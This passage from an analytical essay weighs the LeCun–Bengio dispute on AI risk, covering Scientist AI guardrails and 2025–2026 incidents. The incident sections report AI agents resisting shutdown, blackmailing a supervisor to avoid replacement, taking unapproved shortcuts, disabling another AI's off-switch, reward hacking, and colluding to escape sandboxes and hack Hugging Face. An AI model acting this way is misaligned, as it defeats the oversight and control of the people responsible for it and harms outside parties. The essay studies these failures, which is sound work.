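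The consensus they hope for would be much weaker evidence if AI researchers agreed mainly so that politicians would listen to them. The agreement among climate scientists impresses people because it came from measuring temperatures and testing explanations.

### How much weight does an equal deserve?

Hinton raised expert opinion again in autumn 2023, complaining that LeCun gave too little weight to other equally qualified experts. LeCun replied that those experts' assumptions were wrong.

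Hinton's complaint is stronger than it may sound, because keeping a very small estimate when others disagree takes extreme confidence. Suppose LeCun thinks the risk is one in 100 million and an equally qualified colleague thinks it is 10%. If LeCun allows even a 1% chance that his colleague is right, his estimate should rise to about 0.1%, which is 100,000 times higher. To keep his estimate at one in a million, he would have to be 99.999% sure that his colleague was wrong.

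Hinton's rule has a flaw, though, because it gives the most influence to whoever gives the highest estimate. If 99 experts put a risk at zero and one alarmist puts it at 50%, the average is an alarming 0.5%, all of it due to one person. Hinton's and Bengio's views also aren't independent, since they know each other well and reacted to the same few products. If they share a mistaken assumption, their agreement counts for little more than one opinion.

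A median avoids the first of these problems, since one extreme answer hardly moves it. Ng's letter cites the computer scientist Chris Manning, who says that a large, quiet majority in the AI community doesn't share the loud fears of extinction. Yet in the 2023 survey of AI researchers that Bengio has discussed, the median answer was a 5% chance of harm on that scale. Researchers may be guessing, and those who worry may be more likely to answer. But if the survey is roughly right, the quiet majority doesn't think the risk is negligible.

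It is also unclear what "equally qualified" means here. A Turing Award is good evidence that somebody understands neural networks, but much weaker evidence that they can judge whether companies will hold back a dangerous product or how well governments would respond. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) examined 49 panels of experts and found that the experts' performance differed by far more than chance would explain. Weighting their best guesses by measured performance reduced the error by 43% compared with weighting them equally. Researchers can do this when some of the questions have known answers, but nobody has a record of predicting the effects of superhuman machines, so there is nothing to base the weights on.

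LeCun could therefore say that he was right to judge the arguments instead of counting the experts. *Argument Screens Off Authority*, an essay on reasoning, partly supports this. In it, a man called Arthur hears two people make surprising claims about rocks and, with nothing else to go on, sensibly trusts the one with better credentials. When two others make claims about physics and explain their reasons, he believes the one with the better argument. An audience member in Toronto who couldn't follow the technical points had good reason to give weight to the speakers' reputations, but LeCun can follow them, so he has less reason to defer.

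But that doesn't entitle him to near-certainty. Hinton and Bengio can also follow the arguments, and they had the same training and much the same evidence. At least one of the three is wrong, and none of them can rule himself out because he feels confident. Their disagreement is evidence that what they all know isn't enough to settle the question. It doesn't imply that the risk is 50%, or any other figure, but it makes an estimate of one in 100 million very hard to defend, and certainty of disaster just as hard.

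LeCun can reasonably reply that the others' assumptions are wrong only if he can show which ones and why. He has done this best for the assumption that intelligence brings a wish to dominate, but Hinton's and Bengio's arguments don't depend on it. His bet against language models is more useful because everyone will be able to see whether he was right. If he wins, he will have shown that he judges architectures better than his critics do, but not that the next architecture will be easier to control.

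## Should AI systems have goals at all?

LeCun's obedient machines would have goals, with guardrails to keep them from doing harm, while Bengio would rather start from a system that has no goals of its own. They argued about this on Facebook in February 2026, after Bengio spoke at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi. According to Aktagon's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), Bengio told the summit that instructing AI systems to be helpful and harmless isn't enough. He proposed systems that predict the world but, like the laws of physics, have no goals. People would decide what to do with the predictions.

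At the same summit, LeCun said that machines were still far from human-level intelligence, according to French Tech Journal's *Yann LeCun Pushes Back on AGI Hype at India AI Summit* (2026). In his post, which *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* reproduces, he rejected Bengio's whole premise because he didn't think any system could "do anything useful without an objective". He agreed that LLMs are unsafe, but said this was because they have no objectives and only emulate the people who wrote their training text. He therefore recommended building systems that "can do nothing else but fulfilling the goals we give them", within guardrails, which is the opposite of Bengio's plan.

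Bengio replied that he opposed hidden goals that arise in training, not all goals. Balázs Kégl, a machine-learning researcher, described this as a distinction between explicit and implicit goals, and Bengio accepted that description.

Part of the dispute was about the word "objective". A weather model has an objective in the sense that engineers train it to minimize its forecasting errors. It doesn't prefer sunshine to rain, but farmers still find it useful. LeCun's claim is true of objectives that guide training, and Bengio's system would have one of those. The claim is doubtful if it means that a useful system must want something to happen in the world. LeCun could answer that the forecast is useful only because the farmer wants a harvest. Bengio would probably agree, since he wants people rather than AI systems to have the goals.

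LeCun's explanation of why LLMs are unsafe fits a model that has only learned to imitate text. Developers also reward current models for completing tasks and pleasing raters, which gives those models something much closer to an objective. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) think that a model trained to imitate human writing may pick up human drives such as self-preservation, and that rewarding it for its effect on raters favours answers that steer people.

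The two men agree on more than LeCun's post suggests. Both consider current LLMs unsafe, and both think that if a machine has goals, people should choose them and be able to read them. They disagree about whether a powerful planner with such goals and good guardrails would be safe.

### What makes a system an agent

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, set out the plan for Scientist AI, which LawZero is now developing. They describe agency as a combination of three things, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree:

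- Affordances are the actions open to a system. In *The Scientist AI* (2026), Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues contrast a scale, which can only display weights, with a language model that can send emails and run code.
- Goal-directedness is a preference for one outcome over another, all else being equal. A chess program has it because it prefers winning to losing.
- Intelligence is the ability to learn, remember and reason.

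This definition of a goal is stricter than the everyday one. Suppose a program estimates from X-rays whether a patient has a tumour. By this definition, it has no preference if its makers train it to match the evidence as closely as possible, but it does have one if they count a missed tumour as twice as bad as a false alarm. Most patients would want somebody to lean towards caution. On Bengio's approach, the program would report, for example, a 3% chance of a tumour, and a doctor would decide, or a written rule would specify, that 3% is enough for another scan. This makes the caution an explicit goal, and anybody can see how strong it is.

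In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI needs intelligence, goals and affordances (ways to act on the world) to get out of control in the ways they fear, so removing one should prevent most of the danger. Scientist AI would have no goals and, as a further precaution, few affordances, because it could only answer questions with probabilities. A forum critique, *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, objects that enough intelligence easily leads to the other two. This is plausible for affordances, since a clever system might persuade people to act for it, but less obvious for goals, since a weather model's forecasts can improve without the model acquiring any.

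### Estimating what is true

A model that learns from text learns what people say, which is often false or self-serving. To address this, LawZero labels the data before training. It labels measurements, proofs and the outputs of computations as facts, and nearly everything else as a record that somebody said something. For example, the false claim that the Sun revolves around the Earth becomes the true statement that Ptolemy wrote it. The system then has to work out whether the claim itself is true. Fornasiere and colleagues point out that if people flooded the internet with text saying that the Earth is flat, an ordinary model would lean towards agreeing, while theirs would learn more about the people who say so.

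The system then weighs theories that could explain all these records. It gives each theory *T* a probability in the light of the data *D*:

P(T | D) ∝ P(T) × P(D | T)

The first factor favours simple theories. It halves with every extra bit needed to write a theory down, so a theory that needs ten more bits than its rival starts out 1,024 times less likely. The second factor favours theories that fit the data. To answer a question, the system averages the answers of all the theories, weighted by their probabilities. Nobody can compute this average exactly for theories of the whole world, so LawZero wants to train a neural network to approximate it.

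A second component, the generator, proposes hypotheses and arguments for the estimator to assess. Fornasiere and colleagues don't require the generator to be neutral. It may produce misleading or self-serving arguments, as a lawyer might, as long as the estimator judges them fairly.

### Vetoing another system's actions

Bengio expects companies to build agents anyway, so one of the main uses he proposes for the estimator is as a guardrail. An agent proposes an action, the estimator predicts its chance of causing harm, and ordinary code blocks the action if that chance is above a limit.

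Suppose an AI agent that looks after a hospital's computers plans to restart a server, and the limit on the probability of harm is 1 in 1,000. The estimator gives a 98% probability to the theory that the bedside monitors don't need this server, so a restart would be harmless, and 2% to the theory that they do. If they do need it, a restart at night, with nobody at the bedsides, is certain to harm a patient, while a restart during the day, with nurses present, has a 2% chance of doing so.

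- Restart at night: 0.98 × 0 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.02. The guardrail refuses.
- Restart by day: 0.98 × 0 + 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. The guardrail lets it through.

A system that relied only on the likeliest theory would predict no harm in either case and allow both. Avoiding this mistake is the main safety advantage of averaging over theories, and it matters most when a disaster depends on something that is probably not true.

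Somebody still has to choose the limit. The guardrail would also refuse the daytime restart if the limit were 1 in 10,000, and it would allow the one at night if the limit were 1 in 20. Small risks also add up. If the agent takes 1,000 actions, each with an independent 0.0004 chance of harm, there is a 33% chance that at least one causes harm, even though the guardrail allowed them all. Bengio and colleagues recognise this problem in the 2026 paper and suggest dividing a total risk budget among the system's outputs. A budget of 1 in 1,000 for the whole series would limit each action to a risk of about one in a million, which would rule out a good deal of ordinary work.

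That paper also replaces the plain limit with a limit on how much the system's output raises the risk, compared with withholding it. It measures the increase in log-odds, which are ln(p / (1 − p)) for a probability *p*, and counts a decrease as zero. The two rules can produce opposite results. The table applies the newer rule to actions, with an illustrative limit of 1 on the increase.

| Risk without the action | Risk with it | Plain limit of 1 in 1,000 | Increase in log-odds | Limit of 1 on the increase |
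|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0004 | Allows | 1.39 | Refuses |
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | Refuses | 5.32 | Refuses |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | Refuses | 0 | Allows |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | Refuses | 0.41 | Allows |

The newer rule is better in the third case, where the action could be an operation on a patient who will probably get worse without it. It looks worse in the fourth, where it allows an action that makes harm 10 percentage points more likely, because the situation was already dangerous. Neither rule defines harm. Bengio and colleagues call this a normative decision for people to make and don't try to settle it.

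### Can a predictor stay free of goals?

Publishing a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if an AI system publishes a low estimate of that risk, but a 99% chance if it publishes a high one, because frightened customers would withdraw their money. Either 5% or 99% would then be a correct estimate if published.

If developers reward the system for the accuracy of its published forecasts, it scores better by causing the panic. Its average squared error is 0.0475 if it says 5% and 0.0099 if it says 99%, because a doomed bank is easier to predict than a sound one. A system that aims only for accuracy could therefore learn to make the world more predictable. This is the best argument for LeCun's suspicion that goals are unavoidable.

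Bengio's reply is that the danger comes from using the results of published predictions in training. Scientist AI would learn only from a fixed set of data, and nothing in its training would reward a prediction for what happened after somebody acted on it. LawZero calls this consequence invariance. To deal with the bank, the system would answer hypothetical questions of the form "if you published *q*, how likely would failure be?" It would find that two values of *q* come true:

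q = P(failure | the system publishes q)

Separate code would then choose between them using a rule that people can inspect, such as picking the one that leads to less harm. That rule expresses a goal, but an explicit one. Fornasiere and colleagues admit that getting accurate answers to these hypothetical questions is an open problem.

It may also be harder to keep consequences out of a company's decisions than out of its training algorithm. The rule forbids developers to choose among versions of the predictor by how well they did in use. A company that trains five versions and keeps the one its customers like best, which may be the one that flatters them, is selecting for consequences even if its code doesn't use them.

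Even with neutral training, a dangerous predictor might arise by chance. The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues gives an upper bound on the probability of this:

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

- R is the share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training error, taken at the level of error where that share is largest.
- C is the most by which training can multiply that share.

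If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion. To show why R should be tiny, they imagine a predictor that guards a mental-health chatbot. It would have to misjudge 100 critical messages for each of 100 users before the harm they describe occurs. If one predictor in 100 makes any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, only one in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ makes all 10,000.

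They say that this number is only illustrative and that their theorem doesn't assume independence. But the assumption matters a lot. Suppose a predictor falsely believes that flattery never hurts anybody. It could then misjudge all 10,000 messages for the same reason, and if one predictor in 100 has that belief, the share is 1%. They could answer that such a belief would conflict with other things the predictor knows and so raise its training error. That may be true of flattery, which people have written a lot about, but it is less reassuring for a kind of harm that nobody has described yet.

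Thorstad's objection that real training doesn't pick values at random can be raised against this argument, as it can against Turner's count of shuffled reward functions. C is meant to deal with that objection, but nobody can calculate C or R in practice. Researchers could disprove a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors, but failing to find any wouldn't prove it. The theorem therefore identifies what LawZero has to show, but it doesn't yet show that the system would be safe.

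A different form of the same objection applies to LeCun's design. He wants his machine to have goals, so he only needs to rule out the ones nobody gave it. But its critic learns from the costs the machine incurs as it acts, which is the kind of feedback Bengio wants to exclude. Bengio has the better plan for hidden goals because he at least has a method for preventing them.

### Can it learn causes without acting?

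*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* expresses doubt that a system can understand the world without acting in it. Suppose hospital records show that patients who take a certain drug die more often. The drug may be killing them, or doctors may be giving it to the sickest people. More records of the same kind won't necessarily distinguish these explanations, but giving the drug to randomly chosen patients would. The critique concludes that a system that learns only from associations can't work out causes, however much data it has, whereas a reinforcement learning system can because it acts.

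Bengio's plan relies on more than associations. In the 2026 paper, the predictor must answer questions about interventions, such as how likely a patient is to die if somebody gives them the drug, whatever the reason for giving it. The predictor would need evidence to answer such questions, and its training data would include the results of past experiments. A commenter on the critique adds that causes generally come before their effects and that people are usually right when they say what caused what. The critic replies that this would make the system an index of human knowledge rather than a scientist.

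The 2025 paper also replies that the system can help design experiments without carrying them out. It would look for the experiments likely to reveal the most about which theory is right, and people would run them. If the two explanations of the drug deaths are equally likely and a trial would settle the matter, the trial would provide one bit of information, while another year of the same hospital records might provide almost none. Scientists don't always need to intervene in what they study. Astronomers, for example, have learned a great deal about what makes stars explode without experimenting on them.

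If nobody runs the trial, the system stays undecided. Suppose it considers the two explanations equally likely, and the drug kills 10% of patients under one and none under the other. The predicted risk is then 5%, and the hospital's guardrail refuses the drug, even if it is harmless and would help. Fornasiere and colleagues accept this as a consequence of their design, which gives the system no goal of resolving its own uncertainty. This makes the system cautious as a guardrail but slow at research. LeCun's machine would do better here because it can try things and see what happens, but it would sometimes try something dangerous.

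### Would anyone choose it when agents sell?

The same critic predicts that Bengio's team will always be behind laboratories that let their AI explore. Bengio and colleagues answer that the predictor can be part of a larger system that searches databases, runs simulations and uses other tools. Ordinary code or people would direct these activities, and the predictor would use the results without being rewarded for it. This answers the charge that a system without goals can't gather information. It doesn't show that customers would prefer such a system to an agent that books flights and writes software, and the paper leaves the design of a full agent to later work.

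Cost is another obstacle. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that most attempts at safety by design either avoid neural networks or depart significantly from how the best models are normally trained. LawZero keeps the neural network, but its long-term plan is to train from scratch, because an existing LLM might already have picked up human drives. The 2026 paper argues that the resulting model could in principle match an LLM's predictive power given the same data and computing power, though the authors haven't tested this. A company would have to pay for a new model before knowing whether it was as good as the one it already sells.

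LawZero's short-term plan would take fewer resources. It would adapt an existing LLM into a guardrail that explains what might go wrong with a proposed action and estimates the risk. Even the forum critic likes this idea. The guardrail would give weaker assurances because it would start out as the kind of model that Bengio distrusts, but a company could add it to a product without giving up its agents.

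LeCun has the easier commercial argument because he is offering machines that act. But his guardrails are also a disadvantage whenever the safe way of doing a job is slower, and a rival could sell the same kind of planner with looser guardrails. So neither design removes the temptation to choose a less safe product. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues wrote that technical solutions alone can't prevent people from misusing Scientist AI or turning it into an agent, and they called for laws and international treaties.

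Bengio himself seems to expect agents to spread. In the abstract of a 2026 conference talk, *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, he gives the commercial value of automating human work as one reason AI systems are becoming better agents so quickly, and he suggests using his system to monitor agents that nobody fully trusts. If people mostly use it that way, the goal-free predictor will be monitoring planners that have goals.

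### A planner looking for loopholes

LeCun wrote in his post that such a planner would have to respect its guardrails "by construction". The 2025 paper returns to an objection from the 2019 thread, that nobody can list every unacceptable action in advance. For example, an AI told to reduce the prevalence of deadly diseases could succeed completely by eliminating all life. A safety goal would have gaps too, and the AI would have a reason to look for those gaps when the safety goal conflicted with its main goal.

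Bengio's guardrail also has to work from an incomplete definition of harm, but it can weigh several interpretations of it. Suppose the rule is that an agent mustn't harm customers. The estimator assigns a 90% probability to "harm" meaning only physical injury and a 10% probability to it also including financial loss. If an investment has a 50% chance of wiping out a customer's savings, the estimated chance of breaking the rule is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. That exceeds a limit of 1 in 1,000, so the guardrail blocks the investment. A guardrail that measured only physical injury would allow it. This improves on a fixed rule, especially for vague requirements such as LeCun's "empathy".

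In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition of harm that an optimizer could not exploit would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They say they don't need one, because nothing in training pushes their predictor to exploit the definition. That is a good answer for the predictor, but an agent whose plans need the predictor's approval does have a reason to exploit any gap. As with the learned critic that Bengio warned LeCun about in 2019, the more plans the agent tries, the more likely it is to find one that the predictor wrongly approves.

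Bengio's team proposes some defences in the 2025 paper. The guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it watches, and it would get extra time to think when a request looks like an attack. The team also suggests building the agent out of Scientist AI, so that the guardrail doesn't face an opponent with hidden goals. But the team says more research is needed to know whether a guardrail could guarantee safety against an agent that hides its goals, and the 2026 theorem doesn't cover agents built on top of the predictor.

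A separate predictor would still help LeCun's design, in which the plan and the guardrail check share one world model and therefore its mistakes. A second system trained on other data might catch some of them. LeCun could use one without contradicting his position, and Bengio's position allows the guarded agent to be an objective-driven machine with goals that people wrote down. They would still disagree about how powerful that machine could safely become.

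## Do the incidents of 2025 and 2026 support either side?

By 2025, researchers could test part of this dispute on working systems. Companies were selling agents built on LLMs, so anyone could give one a task, tell it to stop and see what it did.

Instrumental convergence predicts that a system pursuing a goal will tend to resist interruption and gather resources when doing so helps it reach the goal, even if it has no wish to survive, as with Russell's coffee robot.

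LeCun's statements since 2019 imply that machines will behave like this only if people design them to or are grossly careless about safeguards. The exception for carelessness makes his view hard to test, since he can blame almost any incident on the people in charge. But his view still implies that competent builders should rarely see such behaviour, and that a simple safeguard should stop it when they do.

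### Shutdown in the middle of a maths test

Palisade Research, a non-profit that looks for dangerous behaviour in AI systems, ran the best-known shutdown tests. Thorstad (2026) recounts in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that Palisade asked 13 models to solve a series of maths problems, which the models requested one at a time. Partway through, a notice told the model that its next request would run a script to shut it down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it answered later problems anyway. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

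Palisade then told the models to comply with shutdown. Resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance was still 67% when Palisade told it to comply even if this interrupted its task, and fell to 2% only when Palisade told it that shutdown took priority over everything else.

These instructions are roughly equivalent to LeCun's safeguard terms. One sentence was enough for two of the models, as he would expect. Grok 4 better supports Russell, because its makers would have had to find the right wording before they needed it.

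Researchers at Google DeepMind replied that ambiguous instructions explained the resistance. The models were told to finish the problems and to accept shutdown, but the instructions did not make it clear enough which took priority or what accepting shutdown involved. According to Thorstad, resistance disappeared in three leading models when the researchers explained exactly how to comply. It stayed at zero even when they added that the model would be wiped and replaced by a more capable one.

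That is good evidence against a survival drive, but not against Russell's argument, which doesn't assume one. His robot avoids shutdown so that it can deliver coffee, much as the model avoided shutdown to finish its maths. Ambiguity explains why the model put the task first, and instrumental convergence explains why that led it to avoid shutdown.

Thorstad warns against drawing broad conclusions from one study of one harmless task. He also attributes most of the lasting problem to Grok 4, and thinks the results from the other 12 models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. This reading is fair when models were clearly instructed to comply, but without that instruction the three most capable models resisted nearly every time.

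### Blackmail in a fictional office

Anthropic's "Agentic Misalignment" study, also from 2025, placed models in fictional workplaces. In the case Thorstad describes, Claude 4 had access to emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that models from across the industry sometimes took such actions in these fictional dilemmas.

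Ambiguous instructions are a poor explanation for the blackmail, since it isn't a plausible reading of an order to do office work. In one version, Anthropic gave the models no explicit goal and told them their replacement would share their aims, yet most still resorted to blackmail. The coffee argument doesn't explain this result well either, because the models had no assigned task for the shutdown to interrupt.

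Anthropic later offered another explanation. According to heise's *Anthropic finds answer*, it believes the behaviour came originally from internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on preserving itself. A deadline, an affair and a compromising email are also common elements of thrillers, so the models may have been continuing a familiar kind of story. This fits LeCun's view that LLMs emulate the people who wrote their training text. It gives less support to his claim about deliberate design, since nobody at Anthropic chose to put blackmail into the model.

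Later results support his belief that such behaviour can be fixed. heise reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the test, meaning that none resorts to blackmail. But in a follow-up published by Anthropic, agents in other simulated workplaces altered records, hid a code change and mislabelled a transcript. A perfect score on a known test is therefore weak evidence of how models behave in situations the test doesn't cover.

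### Less dramatic tests

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tried to avoid both the ambiguity and the drama. Their seven tasks resemble ordinary computer work, such as keeping a cloud service running when its budget is short. Each has an approved procedure and a shortcut, such as taking another team's credits without the required approval. The ten models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%, a figure that includes some versions of the tasks in which the rules allowed it. Two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of the shortcuts.

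Telling the models that success was critical made little difference to how often they took the shortcut. Blocking the approved procedure, so that only the shortcut would work, raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points. Instrumental convergence predicts this increase, because a shortcut is more useful when nothing else works. But the models still didn't take the shortcut in most of the blocked runs, whereas an agent that cared only about the task would have taken it.

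For *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recordings of agents working on two sets of benchmark tasks and in real developers' sessions. They gave seven models a way to check that a request came from their operator. The models failed about 1,200 of 63,000 tests, with failure rates of 0.8% on one benchmark, 3.6% on the other and 1.4% in the developers' sessions. In most failures, the agent carried on working, refused or asked to stop later, which is much milder than blackmail.

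Some agents failed to stop even after confirming that the request was genuine. This happened in roughly nine of every 1,000 tests in the developers' sessions. That figure somewhat overstates resistance, because in 18.5% of those failures the agent agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone. Other cases look more like the coffee robot. When Kimi K3 was asked to stop because its budget was nearly exhausted, it reasoned that it had to apply its fix before the budget ran out.

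Biyani and colleagues also ran tests without any way to check requests, and planted fake requests in files that the agents read. The table gives results from Terminal-Bench 2, the benchmark with the higher failure rate.

| Model | Didn't stop, with a way to check | Didn't stop, with no way to check | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
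| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |

Anthropic's Fable 5 ignored almost a quarter of the genuine requests when it couldn't check them, but it was very hard to fool. The off-switch game helps explain why this may be reasonable, since a command that anybody could have planted is weak evidence of what the operator wants. Letting the model check the request removed most of the problem, which gives some support to LeCun's optimism about engineering. But no model complied every time in every setting.

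Another result fits neither side's prediction well. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz saw Gemini 3 Flash disable the shutdown mechanism of another AI it had got on well with. Google DeepMind researchers had found that models almost stopped scheming to preserve themselves when prompts no longer stressed the importance of a goal, but Song, a member of the Berkeley–Santa Cruz team, said their prompts contained no such language. Protecting another machine doesn't obviously help a model with its own task. Loyalty learned from human writing seems at least as good an explanation as pursuit of that task, and Bengio has warned that models may pick up human drives this way.

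### The hacking of Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure. *Security incident disclosure* (Hugging Face, 2026) reports that the intruder reached some internal datasets and credentials, but that the company found no tampering with its public models. Hugging Face didn't yet know whose AI was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own agents had carried out the break-in.

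OpenAI had been measuring how well its models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, a model must use a weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately in sandboxes without internet access. It had also left off safeguards that its customers' versions have, to see the most the models could do.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some tasks may have no solution. The agents rarely gave up. They set up an unauthorized message board inside OpenAI's systems, shared what they found, and got onto the internet. Of the tasks they discussed on the board, 93% were among the unsolved 198, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. The attack grew out of agents having a goal they couldn't reach by permitted means, the condition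 that had raised rule-breaking most in *Instrumental Choices*.

METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study risks from AI, examined the agents' transcripts for 7 to 13 July. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the board and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Within four hours the agents had a general way to cheat on the test, but they worried that the automatic scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. The most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how to fool the scorer. OpenAI's version of it didn't actually check how an agent had found its answer, so days of hacking couldn't improve the agents' scores.

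Instrumental convergence predicts that agents will gain resources and try to stay switched on. The incident supports the first prediction much better than the second. OpenAI found that some agents left their own tasks to collect access, information and credentials that might help the group. Others deliberately ended their own runs so that the rest could learn something about the scorer. An agent that had a drive to survive or cared only about its own task wouldn't do this. These agents seem to have taken on the group's goal, which the simple coffee example doesn't cover.

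Some agents read the board, judged the hacking unethical and left, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. Another objected to harming an outside company but went ahead after a fellow agent posted "GO", which it treated as authorization. So the agents' training had given them some restraint, but in that case a one-word message from another agent was enough to overcome it.

### Did the agents do as they were asked?

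LeCun told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the incidents were "totally preventable". He blamed poor human oversight and system design, and said many AI laboratories lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity.

He is right that the agents had no grand ambitions. OpenAI described them as "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal. But OpenAI had asked them to find weaknesses in the software it supplied, not to break into another company. One agent noted in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" before returning to its goal. Agents also tried, unasked, to hide evidence of cheating from the scorer.

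If LeCun means that the agents pursued the goal they were given, he is describing Russell's coffee robot, which carries out its order in ways its owner would hate.

Nobody designed the agents to behave this way, either. OpenAI reviewed the training of the main model involved and found that elaborate cheating had become more common during one training run and had sometimes earned rewards. In one case, an agent assigned to recreate a software package obtained the original, copied it and received a high reward. OpenAI was looking for such tricks and trying to remove them, but it missed some. Such an oversight is a third possibility besides deliberate design and gross carelessness, unless every mistake in a very large training run counts as gross carelessness.

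### Would competent builders have prevented it?

There is a lot of evidence that people could have prevented the attack. OpenAI has monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It calculates that the current version of the monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. The instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT could also cut its tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold. Gary Marcus, a scientist and longtime critic of the AI companies, interpreted the incident much as LeCun did, calling it "amateur hour" in comments to PBS. Unlike LeCun, who concluded that he had nothing to worry about, Marcus concluded that the industry needs binding standards.

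LeCun's reading of the incident weakens his older claim that competent builders would include the safeguards. OpenAI, one of the leading AI companies, had suitable monitors and left them off. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and the internet without permission. A security alert led staff to the board again on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't have to stop, according to OpenAI's technical report. After an outage in early July, the company blocked the routes it knew about and resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents had a new message board by the next day and were inside Hugging Face's systems by 11 July.

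If this was gross carelessness, it happened at a leading company during routine testing, so nobody should rely on builders to avoid it. If it wasn't, then competent builders sometimes leave out safeguards that matter. Some other companies would surely do better, as LeCun could answer, but a careful company can't protect the public from a careless one's agents by being careful itself. His remark about laboratories that don't understand cybersecurity is also a poor reason to have "zero concerns" about them.

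The missing safeguards would not have made an attack impossible either. Suppose they reduced the chance that any one agent compromises infrastructure from 50% to 0.5%. With 1,200 agents acting independently, the chance that at least one did so would still be 99.8%. The monitors would then have to catch that agent before it told the others.

LeCun can cite the response to the intrusion in his favour. Hugging Face used AI to detect it and then to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours rather than days, a modest version of the AI police he has proposed since 2019. The commercial models Hugging Face tried first refused to help because their guardrails couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. It had to use an open model on its own computers, which supports LeCun's case for open source. OpenAI locked away the main model involved and paused some of its training, and its largest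 planned run was still on hold in late August. The company held back at considerable cost, but only after its agents had attacked somebody.

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" in its public account, but "a rare and unexpected confluence of events" in its technical report: impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their goals. The exact combination may be rare, but the individual conditions are not. More than a fifth of the test's tasks had never been solved by OpenAI's models, developers want persistent agents, and a message board had already appeared in May.

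### Bengio's claim that researchers saw it coming

Bengio published his open letter on 8 October, a week after briefing the UN Security Council on the recent incidents. He wrote that leading models were causing new and greater harms every week, and that AI researchers had predicted most of them for years or even decades.

He is broadly right about Hugging Face. Olds's stock-trading example in the 2019 thread described a machine that seeks power because power helps with its task, and some of OpenAI's agents gathered credentials for a similar reason. But nobody in that thread predicted that agents would leave each other notes or sacrifice their own runs for the group. A broad prediction is easier to confirm than an exact one, so its success should count for less.

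How far the incident should change someone's estimate depends on what else could explain it. Suppose someone puts the chance that instrumental convergence is a serious problem in real agents at 10%. If an attack like this is four times as likely when convergence is a serious problem as when it isn't, the estimate should rise to 31%. LeCun would presumably say that bad sandboxes make such an attack about equally likely either way, so the estimate shouldn't move. The link to impossible tasks makes that hard to accept, because leaky sandboxes explain how the agents got out but not why agents with unsolved tasks were so much more likely to be involved.

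Bengio also wrote that companies had released agents that collude against explicit instructions. The Hugging Face attack is only a partial example of this, because the model mainly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI never intended to release. Greenblatt attributes only about 5% of the activity to the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The attack is better evidence of danger inside AI companies than of danger from their products, which counts against LeCun's advice to regulate products and leave research alone.

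### Does danger require a new architecture?

LeCun has kept to his 2023 view that language models are an "off-ramp" from the road to human-level AI. In January 2026 he warned that the industry was heading for a "dead end", according to a news item from NYU (2026). Capacity reports that later that year he told Axios that AI tools were "still not very good at reasoning".

According to a Korean news report by 박 (2026), *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, Yann LeCun said in Seoul on 12 October that today's AI only reproduces knowledge people have already built up, except in mathematics and software development. He called an AI takeover science fiction because current systems aren't clever enough to control humanity. He said progress would come gradually in many fields, so no superhuman machine would suddenly appear and take over. He still wants an entirely new kind of system that understands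 its surroundings and predicts what to do next.

The exception LeCun makes for mathematics and software is very large. It is hard to do original mathematics without reasoning well. Software runs banks, hospitals and power grids, and an agent that is good at it can do damage without any experience of the physical world. OpenAI's agents found previously unknown weaknesses and ran research projects lasting several days, even if the aim was to cheat on a test. AI research also consists largely of mathematics, programming and experiments on computers, so the two fields cover much of the work of building the next AI systems, which is where Bengio expects a sudden acceleration to begin.

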